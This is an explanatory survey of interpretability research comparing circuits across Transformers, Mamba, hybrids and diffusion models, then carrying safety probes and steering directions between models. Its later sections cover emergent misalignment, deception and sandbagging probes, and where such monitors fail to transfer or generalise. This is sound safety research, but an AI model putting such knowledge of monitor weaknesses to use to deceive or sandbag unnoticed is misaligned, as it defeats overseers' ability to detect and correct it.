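Suppose a Transformer has read the tokens "Ada", "Lovelace", "met", "Ada" and has to predict the next one. An induction circuit arrives at "Lovelace" in two steps:

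1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it and copies information about that token. The vector at "Lovelace" now also records that "Ada" came before it.
2. In a later layer, an induction head at the second "Ada" searches for a position where the recorded previous token is "Ada". It attends to "Lovelace" and raises the score of "Lovelace" as the next token.

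The search works through the attention score, which is the dot product of a query from the current position and a key from the earlier one. Write $e(\cdot)$ for a token's own vector and $p(\cdot)$ for what the previous-token head adds. The vector at "Lovelace" is then roughly $e(\text{Lovelace})+p(\text{Ada})$, and the score for attending to it from the second "Ada" contains the term

$$\big(W_Q\,e(\text{Ada})\big)\cdot\big(W_K\,p(\text{Ada})\big)$$

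Training can adjust the matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ so that this term is large when the two tokens match and small when they don't. In a single-layer attention-only model, the key at "Lovelace" would contain nothing about the token before it, so the search would fail. Single-layer models did fail in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026), which uses a simplified copying task. In two-layer models, previous-token heads formed in the first layer and induction heads in the second, just as the loss dropped.

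Next-token prediction favours this circuit because names, variable names in code and stock phrases recur in text. The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never appeared in training. In an extreme case, a sequence of random draws from 50,000 equally likely tokens is followed by an exact copy. No model can get its average loss below $\ln 50{,}000\approx10.8$ on the first pass, but a model that can find its place in the first copy can get close to zero on the second. The gain on ordinary text is much smaller, but next-token prediction still favours the circuit in any architecture that can store earlier tokens and look them up.

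The classic evidence comes from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, in which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) followed 34 Transformers through training. They defined an induction head as one that, on a repeated sequence of random tokens, attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raises that token's score. At every size they tested, models with more than one layer abruptly formed induction heads early in training and, at the same time, became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Changes to the architecture that shifted when the heads could form also shifted when the improvement happened.

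Removing induction heads from small models greatly reduced their ability to learn from context, which is causal evidence that the heads contribute to it. The evidence for large models was mostly correlational, so Olsson and colleagues' boldest hypothesis, that induction heads account for most of what large models learn from their context, was less secure than the finding that the heads exist. All 34 models had attention layers, so the circuit formed each time from a component they shared.

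### Matching features between Pythia and Mamba

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compares Pythia-160M, a Transformer, with Mamba-130M to test whether findings extend to models without attention. Both models were trained on the Pile and use the same tokenizer. This makes any difference between them easier to attribute to architecture, but the shared data could explain a similarity.

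Mamba has hardly any counterpart to a Transformer's MLP neurons, so Wang and colleagues needed other units to compare. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream after every layer of both models. An autoencoder of this kind turns an activation vector $h$ into a long list of feature strengths and then rebuilds $h$ from them:

$$f_i=\text{ReLU}(w_i\cdot h+b_i),\qquad \hat h=\sum_i f_i\,d_i$$

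Here $d_i$ is the direction assigned to feature $i$. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises large feature strengths, so only a few features are active for each token. Each autoencoder expanded 768 activations into 24,576 features.

Wang and colleagues ran Pythia and Mamba on a million tokens. For each Pythia feature, they searched all of Mamba's layers for the feature whose strength correlated with it most closely. The best match among more than half a million candidates will look good by chance, so they measured several reference points for comparison.

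| What they compared with Pythia's features | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Random features, equally sparse | about 0.2 |
| Mamba's features | 0.681 |
| Features of a Pythia model trained from another seed | 0.725 |
| Features from a second autoencoder on the same Pythia model | 0.806 |

A second autoencoder on the same model didn't reproduce all the features, so its score of 0.806 is a more realistic ceiling than 1. Retraining Pythia lowered the score by 0.081, and switching to Mamba lowered it by only another 0.044. Mamba's score is about 92% of the way from the random baseline to the retrained Pythia's score. The true gap may be somewhat larger, because Mamba has twice as many layers as the retrained Pythia and therefore twice as many candidates for a match.

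The result held at 2.8 billion parameters, where the average was 0.792 for Mamba and 0.847 for another Pythia model. It was weaker for RWKV, a different recurrent design. The average was 0.61 when Wang and colleagues searched RWKV for matches to Pythia's features, and 0.49 when they searched Pythia for matches to RWKV's. The Mamba result may therefore not extend to every alternative to the Transformer.

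The averages also don't show that simple features matched better than abstract ones. More than a quarter of Pythia's features had a match in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95, but features with correlations close to 1 were mostly simple ones that respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark. More abstract features usually scored between 0.3 and 0.8. Some of these low scores are misleading, because two features can respond to the same theme but most strongly to different examples of it. Abstract features also matched less well between the two Pythia models, so the difference in architecture is not the only reason for their lower scores. Wang and colleagues could not identify any feature specific to one architecture, though their method would have had trouble telling such a feature from an abstract one with a poor match.

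Abstract features matter more than features for punctuation marks to anyone hoping to reuse safety findings, but the evidence for them is weaker. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to rate how complex each feature was, and its ratings agreed only loosely with human experts' ratings ($R^2=0.29$).

### Induction without attention heads

Each Mamba layer mixes information between tokens in two stages. A short convolution combines the current token with the three before it, and the result then updates a running state. To find the induction circuit, Wang and colleagues used path patching, which replaces the signal along one route through the model with the signal from an altered input. They took random sequences of the form A B … A and swapped B for another token in the altered version. If a route carries information about B, patching it should lower the model's score for B.

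Replacing the state of layer 17 just before the second A lowered the score by 8.1 to 10.2 points, depending on how far apart the two As were. Layer 20 had an effect of only 0.7 to 2.0 points. The paper describes most other layers as irrelevant, although replacing the state of layer 12 lowered the score by about 2 points at the two longest distances.

They then traced where layer 17 gets its information. In the example with Ada Lovelace, the circuit works as follows:

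1. At "met", the convolution combines information about "Ada" and "Lovelace" from the two preceding positions.
2. Layer 17 stores the pair in its running state.
3. At the second "Ada", the layer retrieves what followed "Ada" the first time and raises the score of "Lovelace".

Surprisingly, the pair enters the state at "met" rather than at "Lovelace", even though the convolution at "Lovelace" already has access to both tokens. Wang and colleagues call this one-token delay the off-by-one motif. Patching the input to the state at B changed the score by at most 0.01, while patching it one token later lowered the score by 9.1 to 16.8. They saw the same delay in an early look at indirect object identification, and they don't know why it develops. Someone who knew the Transformer circuit and patched only the corresponding position in Mamba would have found almost no effect, and might have concluded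 that Mamba has no induction circuit.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the two models implement the same algorithm. That seems right if the algorithm is described as "store each token with the one before it, then look up the current token", but the models implement these steps with different parts. Mamba uses its convolution in place of the previous-token head and its running state in place of the induction head's search. Both steps also appear to take place within layer 17, so the two-layer requirement applies to attention-only Transformers, not to induction in general. The comparison is qualitative, and the circuit analysis covers a single small Mamba model.

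Both models were trained on the Pile, but memorising it can't fully explain the match, because the test sequences were random. The Pile could only have contributed repetitive passages that made the general rule useful to learn, and almost any large collection of text has those.

### A study that found little overlap

Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, seem to contradict this. They mainly study how to improve Mamba by amplifying some of its activations, but they also compare its circuits with a Transformer's in a short appendix passage. They report an activation similarity of 0.78 but a functional similarity of only 0.23, with 5% of features transferable between the architectures. They conclude that features that look alike often encode different information.

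| | Wang and colleagues | Mohan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| State-space model | Mamba-130M | Mamba-130M |
| Transformer | Pythia-160M | GPT-2 Small |
| Same training text and tokenizer | Yes | No |
| Autoencoder | Expands 768 activations to 24,576 features | Compresses 768 activations to 230 |
| Reference points | Random features, another seed, another autoencoder | None alongside the figures |

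The choice of autoencoder could account for much of the disagreement. With only 230 outputs for 768 activations, each output has to combine several features, and two autoencoders may combine them differently even if the underlying features match. The choice of unit also matters a lot. When Wang and colleagues compared individual neurons in Pythia with Mamba's nearest equivalents, the average best correlation between the same two models was 0.291 instead of 0.681.

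The different training text and tokenizers could also lower the overlap, even if the architectures were the same. There is no score for two Transformers trained from different seeds to compare with the 0.23.

Both studies could still be right, because Wang and colleagues measured when features are active, not what they do. Two features may respond to the same words while later layers use them differently. The evidence so far is much stronger that most features match in when they are active than that few match in function, but nobody has properly tested the second claim. A direct test would amplify both features in each matched pair by a comparable amount and check whether the two models' predictions change in the same way. Running the same test on two Pythia models would provide a baseline.

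### Three outcomes to tell apart

A comparison between architectures can come out in at least three ways, and a similarity score alone doesn't separate them.

| Outcome | What researchers would see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same function, same parts | Matching components do the same job, and removing them does the same damage. | Induction heads in two Transformers |
| Same function, different parts | Both models carry out the same steps, but with different components or at different positions. | Induction in Pythia and Mamba |
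| Different function behind similar activations | Features are active on the same inputs, but changing them affects the outputs differently. | Possibly some of the features that Mohan and colleagues compared |

The distinction affects what a laboratory can reuse. If the parts match, it may be able to look for a component in the same place as in the old model. If only the function matches, it can reuse the hypothesis and the test inputs but has to locate the mechanism again. If only the activations match, a monitoring tool could work on ordinary text even though steering the model with the same feature fails.

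### Learning which components correspond

Two methods from 2026 search for shared circuits directly instead of finding a circuit in each model and comparing them afterwards. *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* (Thasarathan, Kowal et al., ICML 2026) trains one set of features on a pair of large vision models at once. The features span several layers of both models and are trained to be sparse and to reproduce the models' outputs. The method then prunes them to a circuit for each class of image, such as "rabbit".

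A few hundred features that appeared in both models' circuits were enough to reproduce 89 to 98% of the full circuits' accuracy in each model. Hundreds of other features were present in both models but belonged to only one model's circuit for the class in question, which is direct evidence that two models can share a feature without using it for the same thing. Thasarathan and colleagues also transferred a class from one model to another without further training the second model, which would be hard to do if the shared features were merely correlated. Since joint training encourages overlap, the percentages would be more informative if compared with those from a control pair, such as a trained model and an untrained one.

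Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, predict a large language model's circuit from a smaller model's. They start with a list $s$ of how important each attention head and MLP block in the small model is to a task. A learned matrix $W$ converts it into scores for the large model's components, and a sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns each score into a number between 0 and 1:

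$$m=\sigma(sW)$$

They then run the large model on a corrupted prompt and partly restore each component to its activation on the original prompt, in proportion to $m$. Training adjusts $W$ so that the restored model behaves as the large model does on the original prompt, with a penalty for restoring too much. This gives a predicted circuit for the large model without running a full circuit search on it.

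The method worked best when going from the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to the 3-billion-parameter one. On tasks that Shao and colleagues left out when training $W$, the predicted circuits scored 0.44 on average, compared with 0.38 for circuits found directly in the larger model and 0.25 for an untrained $W$. Matching components by relative depth alone did no better than the untrained $W$.

Recovery was lower elsewhere. The table gives their results on a multiple-choice task. They define recovery as the predicted circuit's score divided by the direct circuit's score, so even a random circuit scores above zero. The last column shows recovery calculated after subtracting the random circuit's score from both.

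| Models | Random | Predicted | Direct | Reported recovery | Recovery above random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 103% | 105% |
| Llama 3, 1B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 50% | 34% |
| Llama 3, 3B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.46 | 1.02 | 45% | 27% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.07 | 28% | 6% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.37 | 1.13 | 33% | 14% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B to 3B | 0.28 | 0.33 | 1.13 | 29% | 6% |

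With the correction, very little carried over between the Qwen models. The one complete success is partly due to a weak reference, since the direct search scored only 0.47 on the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, less than half its score on any other target. The multiple-choice test set has only 50 questions, so small differences in the table may be noise.

$W$ may have succeeded on left-out tasks by learning to find components that the larger model uses regardless of the task, since Li and Subramani found that circuits made of whole heads and MLP blocks were hardly specific to their tasks. Scrambling the small model's scores reduced performance, but it would also hide which components are generally important. A stricter control would give $W$ the small model's scores from an unrelated task.

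All six pairs stay within one family of Transformers. Recovery is low even between two sizes of Qwen, so there is little reason yet to expect the method to work between a Transformer and Mamba, where many components have no obvious counterpart.

### Where hybrid models keep retrieval

In a hybrid, either the attention layers or the recurrent ones could in principle retrieve earlier tokens. Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, tested three hybrids, Jamba-Mini-1.6 and two sizes of RecurrentGemma. They hid a piece of information in up to 4,096 tokens of irrelevant text and asked each model for it. When they switched off all attention while the model wrote its answer, accuracy fell to zero in all three. Repeating the text and the question, a technique meant to help recurrent models, made no difference.

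In Jamba, about 15% of the attention heads were enough for near-perfect retrieval. Removing all of them lowered scores by only 6.6 points on GLUE, a set of basic language tasks, but by about 42 points on MMLU, a harder test of knowledge and reasoning. Michalak and Abreu take this to mean that harder tasks depend on retrieval. Attention may also perform other functions that MMLU requires.

They conclude that the recurrent layers contribute nothing to retrieval. The experiment is better evidence that attention is necessary, because removing attention also gives every later layer inputs unlike those it had in training. Either way, the result doesn't conflict with the induction circuit in Mamba. A pure Mamba model has to retrieve tokens through its running state, but a hybrid's recurrent layers are trained alongside attention layers that are better at retrieval. So a finding about Mamba's recurrent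 layers may not hold for similar layers in a hybrid.

Some hybrids inherit retrieval from a Transformer. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) replaced most of a Transformer's attention with state-space layers but kept the heads that mattered most for retrieval. Keeping 2% of the heads worked as well as earlier conversions that kept 25 to 50%. Finding retrieval heads in such a hybrid is not evidence of convergence, because its developers kept them from the original Transformer.

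The architecture also affects which kinds of retrieval a model learns easily. *Retrievit* (2026) compares Transformers, state-space models and hybrids on two artificial tasks. Hybrids did best at retrieving short runs of tokens and needed less training data to learn that task. Transformers did best when the task depended on a token's position, apparently because state-space layers give neighbouring positions similar representations, which makes an exact lookup harder. "Retrieval" is therefore too broad a description of a finding to be checked in another architecture.

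There is much less evidence on mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many alternative MLP blocks. Jamba, a mixture-of-experts model, lost retrieval in the same way as the two RecurrentGemma models, which don't use experts. But the experts replace MLP blocks and leave attention unchanged, so this result provides little evidence about circuits that run through the experts.

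### Induction in diffusion language models

Diffusion language models generate text by filling in masked tokens over several rounds, and they can use the text on both sides of a gap. Catruna and Radoi (2026), in *Induction in Both Directions*, trained small diffusion models and ordinary next-token models with the same attention-only architecture, data and training recipe. The two kinds of model differed only in the training objective and in whether attention could use later tokens.

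Catruna and Radoi gave models 256 random tokens followed by an exact repeat and measured how much the repetition raised the log-probability of the correct token. One-layer models gained almost nothing. Two-layer diffusion models gained 4.13 when the other copy came before the token being predicted and 4.07 when it came after. A gain of 4.13 multiplies the token's probability by about 60.

To fill the gap in "Ada ▢ met", the first layer of the diffusion model uses one head to copy the token on the left and another to copy the token on the right. Heads in the second layer look for the same neighbours in the other copy of the text and copy the token between them. Catruna and Radoi built prompts in which the left and right neighbours supported different answers. The models gave the two answers nearly equal probability, and removing either first-layer head shifted the prediction towards the answer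 the other head supported.

The function recurred under a different objective, with the same kind of parts connected somewhat differently. In an ordinary Transformer, the current token is visible and supplies the query for the search. In a diffusion model, every masked position starts with the same vector, so the first-layer heads have to supply the query as well as the key. All six models that Catruna and Radoi analysed were organised this way, though the numbers of the heads varied. The models had no MLP blocks and at most three layers, so the circuit may look different in a large diffusion model.

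Developers often make large diffusion models by retraining an existing next-token model, which raises the question of whether the inherited circuits survive. In *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Kong, Lee and Jo (2026) compared two 7-billion-parameter models with the diffusion models made from them. For each task, they took the 1,000 highest-scoring edges in each model and used the Jaccard index to measure the overlap. They also calculated the average depth of the important components.

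| Task | Overlap, Qwen pair | Overlap, Llama pair | Average layer, Qwen pair | Average layer, Llama pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.193 | 0.088 | 17.5 → 20.4 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Name a later year | 0.290 | 0.054 | 18.7 → 14.4 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Reach a target number by arithmetic | 0.008 | 0.032 | 16.5 → 4.8 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
| Fill in a missing passage | 0.225 | 0.018 | 13.7 → 3.8 | 13.1 → 3.9 |

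Kong and colleagues conclude that retraining largely preserves the inherited circuits when the preceding text is enough to find the answer, as in the first two tasks, but reorganises them when the answer depends on the whole sequence. This fits well with the changes in depth of the important components, which moved about 9 to 12 layers earlier in both pairs on the last two tasks, compared with shifts of less than 6 layers on the others.

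The overlaps fit it less well. In the Qwen pair, the overlap was higher for filling in a passage than for indirect objects, and in the Llama pair it was below 0.1 on every task. Repeated extractions from a single model can disagree, so some of the apparent change may come from the extraction method. Even so, an overlap of 0.008 between a model and its retrained version is very low. Starting from shared weights makes two models more likely to have the same circuit, but retraining on a new objective can still move the computation to different layers.

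## Carrying safety probes and steering directions to a new model

A laboratory can try to translate a truth probe from its old model to its next one instead of labelling new statements and training another probe. To do this, it gives both models the same texts and learns how one model's activations relate to the other's.

*Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues, 2025) used learned maps to carry steering vectors between Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, in one case to remove backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on a larger scale, with 11 models from five families, ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters. Each model served as both the source of a tool and the target, which makes 110 ordered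 pairs.

### Translating a direction

The procedure has five steps:

1. Build the tool in the source model, using labelled prompts.
2. Run both models on the same unlabelled prompts and record their activations at the last token, at the same relative depth.
3. Fit a linear map that predicts the target's activations from the source's.
4. Put the source's activations for the labelled prompts through the map and rebuild the tool from the results.
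5. Apply the rebuilt tool to the target.

Many of these tools are computed as a difference of means. To build a sentiment probe, for example, researchers subtract the source model's mean activation on negative reviews from its mean activation on positive ones to get a direction $\delta_S$. Any constant term in the map between models cancels in this subtraction, so researchers can rebuild the tool for the new model by multiplying $\delta_S$ by the map's matrix $W$ and rescaling the result.

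Armstrong and colleagues fitted $W$ by ridge regression. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the source's and target's activations on the unlabelled prompts, one prompt per row, with the means subtracted. The method minimises

$$\lVert Y-XW\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert W\rVert^2$$

and the solution is

$$W=(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top Y$$

The penalty $\lambda$ discourages large entries in $W$. Without it, the map could fit noise, since a map between two layers of width 4,096 has almost 17 million entries and Armstrong and colleagues had only a few thousand prompts.

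They carried three tools this way: a steering direction that makes a model more likely to refuse a request, a correctness direction, and the sentiment probe. They built the correctness direction from 50 labelled multiple-choice questions by averaging the difference between the activation for the right answer and the mean activation for the wrong ones. To answer a new question, they project the activation for each candidate answer onto this direction and choose the answer with the highest projection.

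### How much of the effect carries over

A carried tool may work badly because the translation failed or because no such tool works well in the target. Armstrong and colleagues therefore compare it with a tool built in the target itself, which they call native. Recovery is

$$R=\frac{E_{\text{carried}}-E_0}{E_{\text{native}}-E_0}$$

where $E_0$ is the result without any tool. Qwen2.5-7B answers 52% of questions in ARC, a science test, correctly when it picks the answer it finds most probable, and 78% with its own correctness direction. If a carried direction raised the score to 74%, recovery would be $22/26$, or about 85%. The formula becomes unstable when the native tool has little effect, so they left such targets out. That removed two of the 11 models for ARC and one for steering.

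The table gives average recovery, except in the last column, where the target's own sentiment probe scores 89.5%.

| What the map learned from | Steering towards refusal | Correctness, ARC | Correctness, TruthfulQA | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| Ordinary questions and prompts of the relevant kind | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| Ordinary questions and similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
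| School mathematics problems only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| Control: random source direction, carried through the first map | 0% | −149% | −3% | 47.5% |
| Control: random direction in the target | 1% | −150% | −6% | 52.2% |

The controls matter most for the steering result, because a push in any direction might change a model's behaviour. Random directions of the same size had almost no effect. The large negative values for ARC are roughly what guessing would produce. The target models average about 57% accuracy without a tool and 79% with their own, so a tool that picks one of four answers at random would have a recovery of about $(25-57)/(79-57)$, or −145%.

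The choice of prompts made a large difference. The map built from ordinary questions recovered only 16% of the ARC gain (95% interval −23% to 46%), although 600 of those questions came from ARC. The correctness direction is applied to a question followed by a candidate answer, but this map was built from questions alone. Adding questions with candidate answers, without indicating which were right, raised recovery to 88%.

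Armstrong and colleagues calculated their intervals by resampling models instead of pairs, since pairs that share a model aren't independent. This made the intervals two to three times wider. They are probably still too narrow, because nine of the 11 models come from three families, and related models aren't independent either.

### When random directions work as well

A direction carried from one model to another can have a large effect and still fail such controls. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment Across Language Model Families* (Syed, 2026) studies emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on insecure code makes it misbehave in other contexts. Syed fine-tuned four small models from different families in the same way and found a direction in each that separated aligned from misaligned activations almost perfectly. Subtracting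 a model's own direction reduced the unwanted behaviour by 21 to 51 percentage points.

Directions carried over from other model families by ridge regression reduced misalignment by up to 46 points, but random directions and directions orthogonal to the correct one did about as well. Syed concludes that the carried directions affect behaviour but are not specific to misalignment, and recommends building probes within each model.

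The outcome measured may explain part of the difference from Armstrong and colleagues' steering result. Many kinds of disturbance can stop a model from doing something, but few will make it give one particular kind of response. The maps may also have been trained on unsuitable prompts. Neither explanation has been tested directly. Without the random directions for comparison, a reader could have taken the 46 points as evidence of a shared mechanism.

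### Deriving the coverage score

Armstrong and colleagues derived a score that helps to predict when a map will work. Suppose that, on the prompts in question, the target's activations really are a linear function of the source's, plus noise:

$$Y=XA+\text{noise}$$

The target's own tool is then $\delta_S A$ on average. Substituting this expression for $Y$ into the formula for $W$ gives an average carried tool of

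$$\delta_S SA,\qquad S=(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top X$$

The carried and native tools therefore differ only by the matrix $S$. To see what $S$ does, divide the source's activation space into perpendicular axes, the eigenvectors of $X^\top X$. The eigenvalue $s_i$ measures how much the prompts vary along axis $i$, and $S$ multiplies the part of the tool along that axis by

$$\frac{s_i}{s_i+\lambda}$$

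If the prompts vary a lot along an axis, this factor is close to 1 and that part of the tool survives. If they don't vary along it at all, the factor is 0 and that part disappears, because the regression has no data on how the axis translates. The coverage score is the share of the tool's length that remains:

$$c=\frac{\lVert\delta_S S\rVert}{\lVert\delta_S\rVert}$$

Consider a tool of length 1 with a component of 0.6 along a well-sampled axis and 0.8 along an unsampled one. With $s_1=99$ and $\lambda=1$, the first factor is 0.99, and the second is 0. The coverage score is

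$$c=\sqrt{(0.6\times0.99)^2+(0.8\times0)^2}\approx0.59$$

Before translation, the remaining part of the tool points entirely along the first axis, about 53° away from the original, so rescaling can restore the tool's length but not its direction. If the laboratory added prompts that raised the second factor to 0.9, the score would rise to about 0.93.

The score also gives a limit on the angle $\theta$ between the average carried and native tools:

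$$\sin\theta\le\kappa\sqrt{1-c^2}$$

Here $\kappa$ is at least 1 and measures how much $A$ shrinks this tool compared with the direction it stretches most. In the example, the limit is about 54° if $\kappa=1$, but once $\kappa$ exceeds 1.24, the limit on the sine is above 1 and rules out no angle.

Across more than 16,000 runs, coverage had a rank correlation with recovery of about 0.7 for the steering and correctness tools and 0.45 for the sentiment probe. Steering runs with coverage of at least 0.95 recovered 99% of the native effect on average, while those below 0.8 recovered 4%. But tools with similar coverage can differ widely in recovery. With the map from ordinary questions, average coverage was 0.58 for ARC and 0.64 for TruthfulQA, but recovery was 16% for ARC and 77% for TruthfulQA. This may be because coverage counts all shrinkage as a loss. If every part of a tool shrank to 0.6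 of its original size, coverage would be 0.6, even though the carried tool would still point in exactly the right direction.

The derivation also explains earlier reports that maps between models fail when the subject changes. When Armstrong and colleagues fitted a map on one subject, it had an average $R^2$ of 0.48 on new prompts from that subject and −1.94 on the other eight. A negative $R^2$ means the map's predictions are worse than using the average activation every time. A single map fitted on all nine subjects reached 0.47, almost as good as the nine separate maps. But a map fitted on eight subjects scored −0.62 on the ninth, so it was not a general translation between the models.

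Coverage doesn't help a laboratory choose between several source models, because it doesn't measure how well a particular pair corresponds. To compare sources, Armstrong and colleagues replaced the target's activations with the map's predictions and measured how much the target's next-token probabilities changed. Choosing the source that caused the smallest change raised average steering recovery from 54% to 67% when the map was trained only on ordinary questions. Choosing the best source in hindsight would have given 80%.

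### What a laboratory saves

A carried tool is useful if it works better than one the laboratory could build in the target model with the same effort. Carrying over the steering direction offered little benefit, because the laboratory needs two kinds of prompt to fit a good map, and those prompts are enough to build the direction in the target from scratch.

Carrying the correctness direction over saved only a few labels. With 200 unlabelled ARC questions in the map, the carried direction worked about as well as one built from 25 labelled questions in the target model. Without any labels, the best option Armstrong and colleagues had in the target was the direction along which its activations for the candidate answers varied most. On ARC, using this direction did worse than using no tool.

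This could save much more work for a property such as deception, where labeling is slow because someone has to establish what the model knew when it answered. Armstrong and colleagues didn't test a tool for this kind of property. Trying this would also require prompts from the situations in which the new model might deceive, since the tool's coverage depends on them.

### Shared reference points instead of a fitted map

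A second approach avoids fitting a map for each pair of models. Researchers choose a set of texts, called anchors, and describe every input by how far it lies from each of them. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, used the angle between activations:

$$r_j(x)=\arccos\frac{h(x)\cdot h(a_j)}{\lVert h(x)\rVert\,\lVert h(a_j)\rVert}$$

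Here $h(x)$ is the model's activation for input $x$, and $h(a_j)$ is its activation for anchor $j$. With 300 anchors, every input becomes a list of 300 angles, whatever the model's width. Rotating the activation space leaves the angles unchanged. If two models place an input at similar angles to the same anchors, a probe trained on one model's angles should work on the other's. Bakker and Louizos joined the activations from all layers into one long vector before measuring the angles, so they didn't have to decide which layers correspond between models.

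Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have the same width and number of layers, so an ordinary probe fits both and can be compared directly with one that reads angles. Bakker and Louizos scored probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing scores 50%. On trivia tasks, ordinary probes moved unchanged between the two models averaged 48.0%, while probes that read angles averaged 94.0%.

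The 94.0 combines scores from an easy task and a harder one. Predicting which option the model will choose scored about 99 on average, while predicting which option is correct scored about 89. The first task is easier because it needs only a signal that the model is about to produce anyway.

The table compares carried probes with probes that use the same kind of angles but were trained on the target's own labelled data. The scores are averages over several targets, except for GPT-OSS-20B. For each target, Bakker and Louizos chose the source whose probe did best on the remaining models.

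| What the probe predicts | Trained on the target | Carried |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, MMLU (two options) | 96.2 | 96.2 |
| Correct answer, TruthfulQA (two options) | 89.1 | 73.1 |
| Unsafe output, BeaverTails prompts | 94.9 | 86.4 |
| Unsafe output, Toxic-chat prompts | 87.5 | 83.6 |
| Whether a mathematics solution will be correct | 81.8 | 78.0 |
| The same, for GPT-OSS-20B | 78.5 to 78.7 | 52.4 to 53.1 |

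The losses for unsafe output look moderate in AUROC, which averages over every threshold, including those that raise too many false alarms to be useful. When Bakker and Louizos allowed false alarms on 10% of safe outputs, the carried probe caught 63.5% of unsafe outputs on BeaverTails prompts, compared with 82.0% for the target model's own probe. On Toxic-chat, the carried probe caught 53.0% and the target's own probe 65.9%.

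Most of the drop on TruthfulQA came from one target model, Llama-3.2-3B. It answered only 55.8% of these two-option questions correctly, and every probe carried over from another model performed near chance on it, although a probe trained on its own activations worked well. Across all the trivia tests, probes transferred much better to models that answered more questions correctly (rank correlation 0.976).

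In another test, a probe carried from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to a 70-billion-parameter one scored 94.8, close to the larger model's own 96.0. A probe carried from the larger model to the smaller one scored 50.5. Perhaps carried probes mostly detect which answer the target model favours, which would make them unreliable for detecting truth when that model is often wrong.

The failure on GPT-OSS-20B needs a different explanation. Trivia probes carried to the same model worked, and a linear probe trained on its own activations could predict whether its mathematics solutions would be correct. The model's activations therefore contained the information, but not in the arrangement that the carried probe relied on. Bakker and Louizos suggest that GPT-OSS-20B's mixture-of-experts architecture may have contributed. Its training also differs from that of the source models, so one failed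 transfer can't identify the cause.

### Deception probes and the length of the prompt

Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, used the same kind of shared reference points to carry a deception probe between three small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B. Each model answered questions on 24 facts, once honestly and once after being told to role-play a story in which the false answer was true. Nyoma represented each activation by its cosine similarities to the activations for 48 neutral prompts, then trained a probe to tell the lies from the honest answers. The probes had an average AUROC of 93.3 when carried to another model family.

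The role-play instructions made the lying prompts longer than the honest ones, so a probe might have detected length or the wording of the instruction. To check whether the probes relied on the wording, Nyoma trained them on role-play lies and tested them on lies from a bluffing game, and vice versa. When the model family changed as well, the average fell to 82.1.

To check whether prompt length explained the transfer, Nyoma padded the honest prompts with filler until they were as long as the lying ones. Transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 remained high, at 87 to 90, but transfer involving Phi-3 collapsed or reversed. From Qwen to Phi-3, the score fell from 96 to nearly 0, so the probe ranked almost every honest answer as more deceptive than almost every lie. The filler also changed Phi-3's activations much more than those of the other two models, so the control may have introduced a new problem.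 With length controlled, the evidence for transfer is limited to Qwen and SmolLM2, and it comes from a small set of facts and lies that the models were told to produce.

Nyoma also tried to steer Qwen2.5-1.5B with its own deception direction. Adding it to honest answers produced incoherent text or expressions of uncertainty, and none of eight attempts produced a plausible lie. Subtracting it from lies never produced a truthful answer. The direction therefore distinguishes honest answers from lies in this model, but steering with it did not control whether the model lied.

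A deception probe can fail on new kinds of lie even within one model. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-play deception in Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on three other deception datasets from the same model. It scored 87.4 on one, but 70.6 on reports of insider trading and 60.6 on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. Probes trained directly on the insider trading and sandbagging datasets scored 93.6 and 86.9 on them, so the activations contained the information needed to detect these kinds of deception.

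The original probe had given too much weight to features specific to role-play. Yoo and Skapars split the activations into 100 components, asked a language model to judge from examples which ones described a general contrast, and retrained the probe on those alone. Its score rose to 88.1 on insider trading but only to 66.2 on sandbagging. A perfect map to a new model would preserve the dependence on role-play of a probe like the original, and testing it on role-play lies in the new model wouldn't reveal the problem.

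### Moving a probe without translating it

When the new model is derived from the old one, the laboratory may not need a map. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each: the developer's chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base on text from its larger R1 model.

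The safe prompts in the training set deliberately contained alarming words, as in a question about how to kill a Python process. The base models' probes had an AUROC of 87.8 to 93.1 on these prompts, and moving the probes to a successor changed the AUROC by −1.1 to +2.7 points. On prompts from other sources, the change was −1.5 to +5.3 points.

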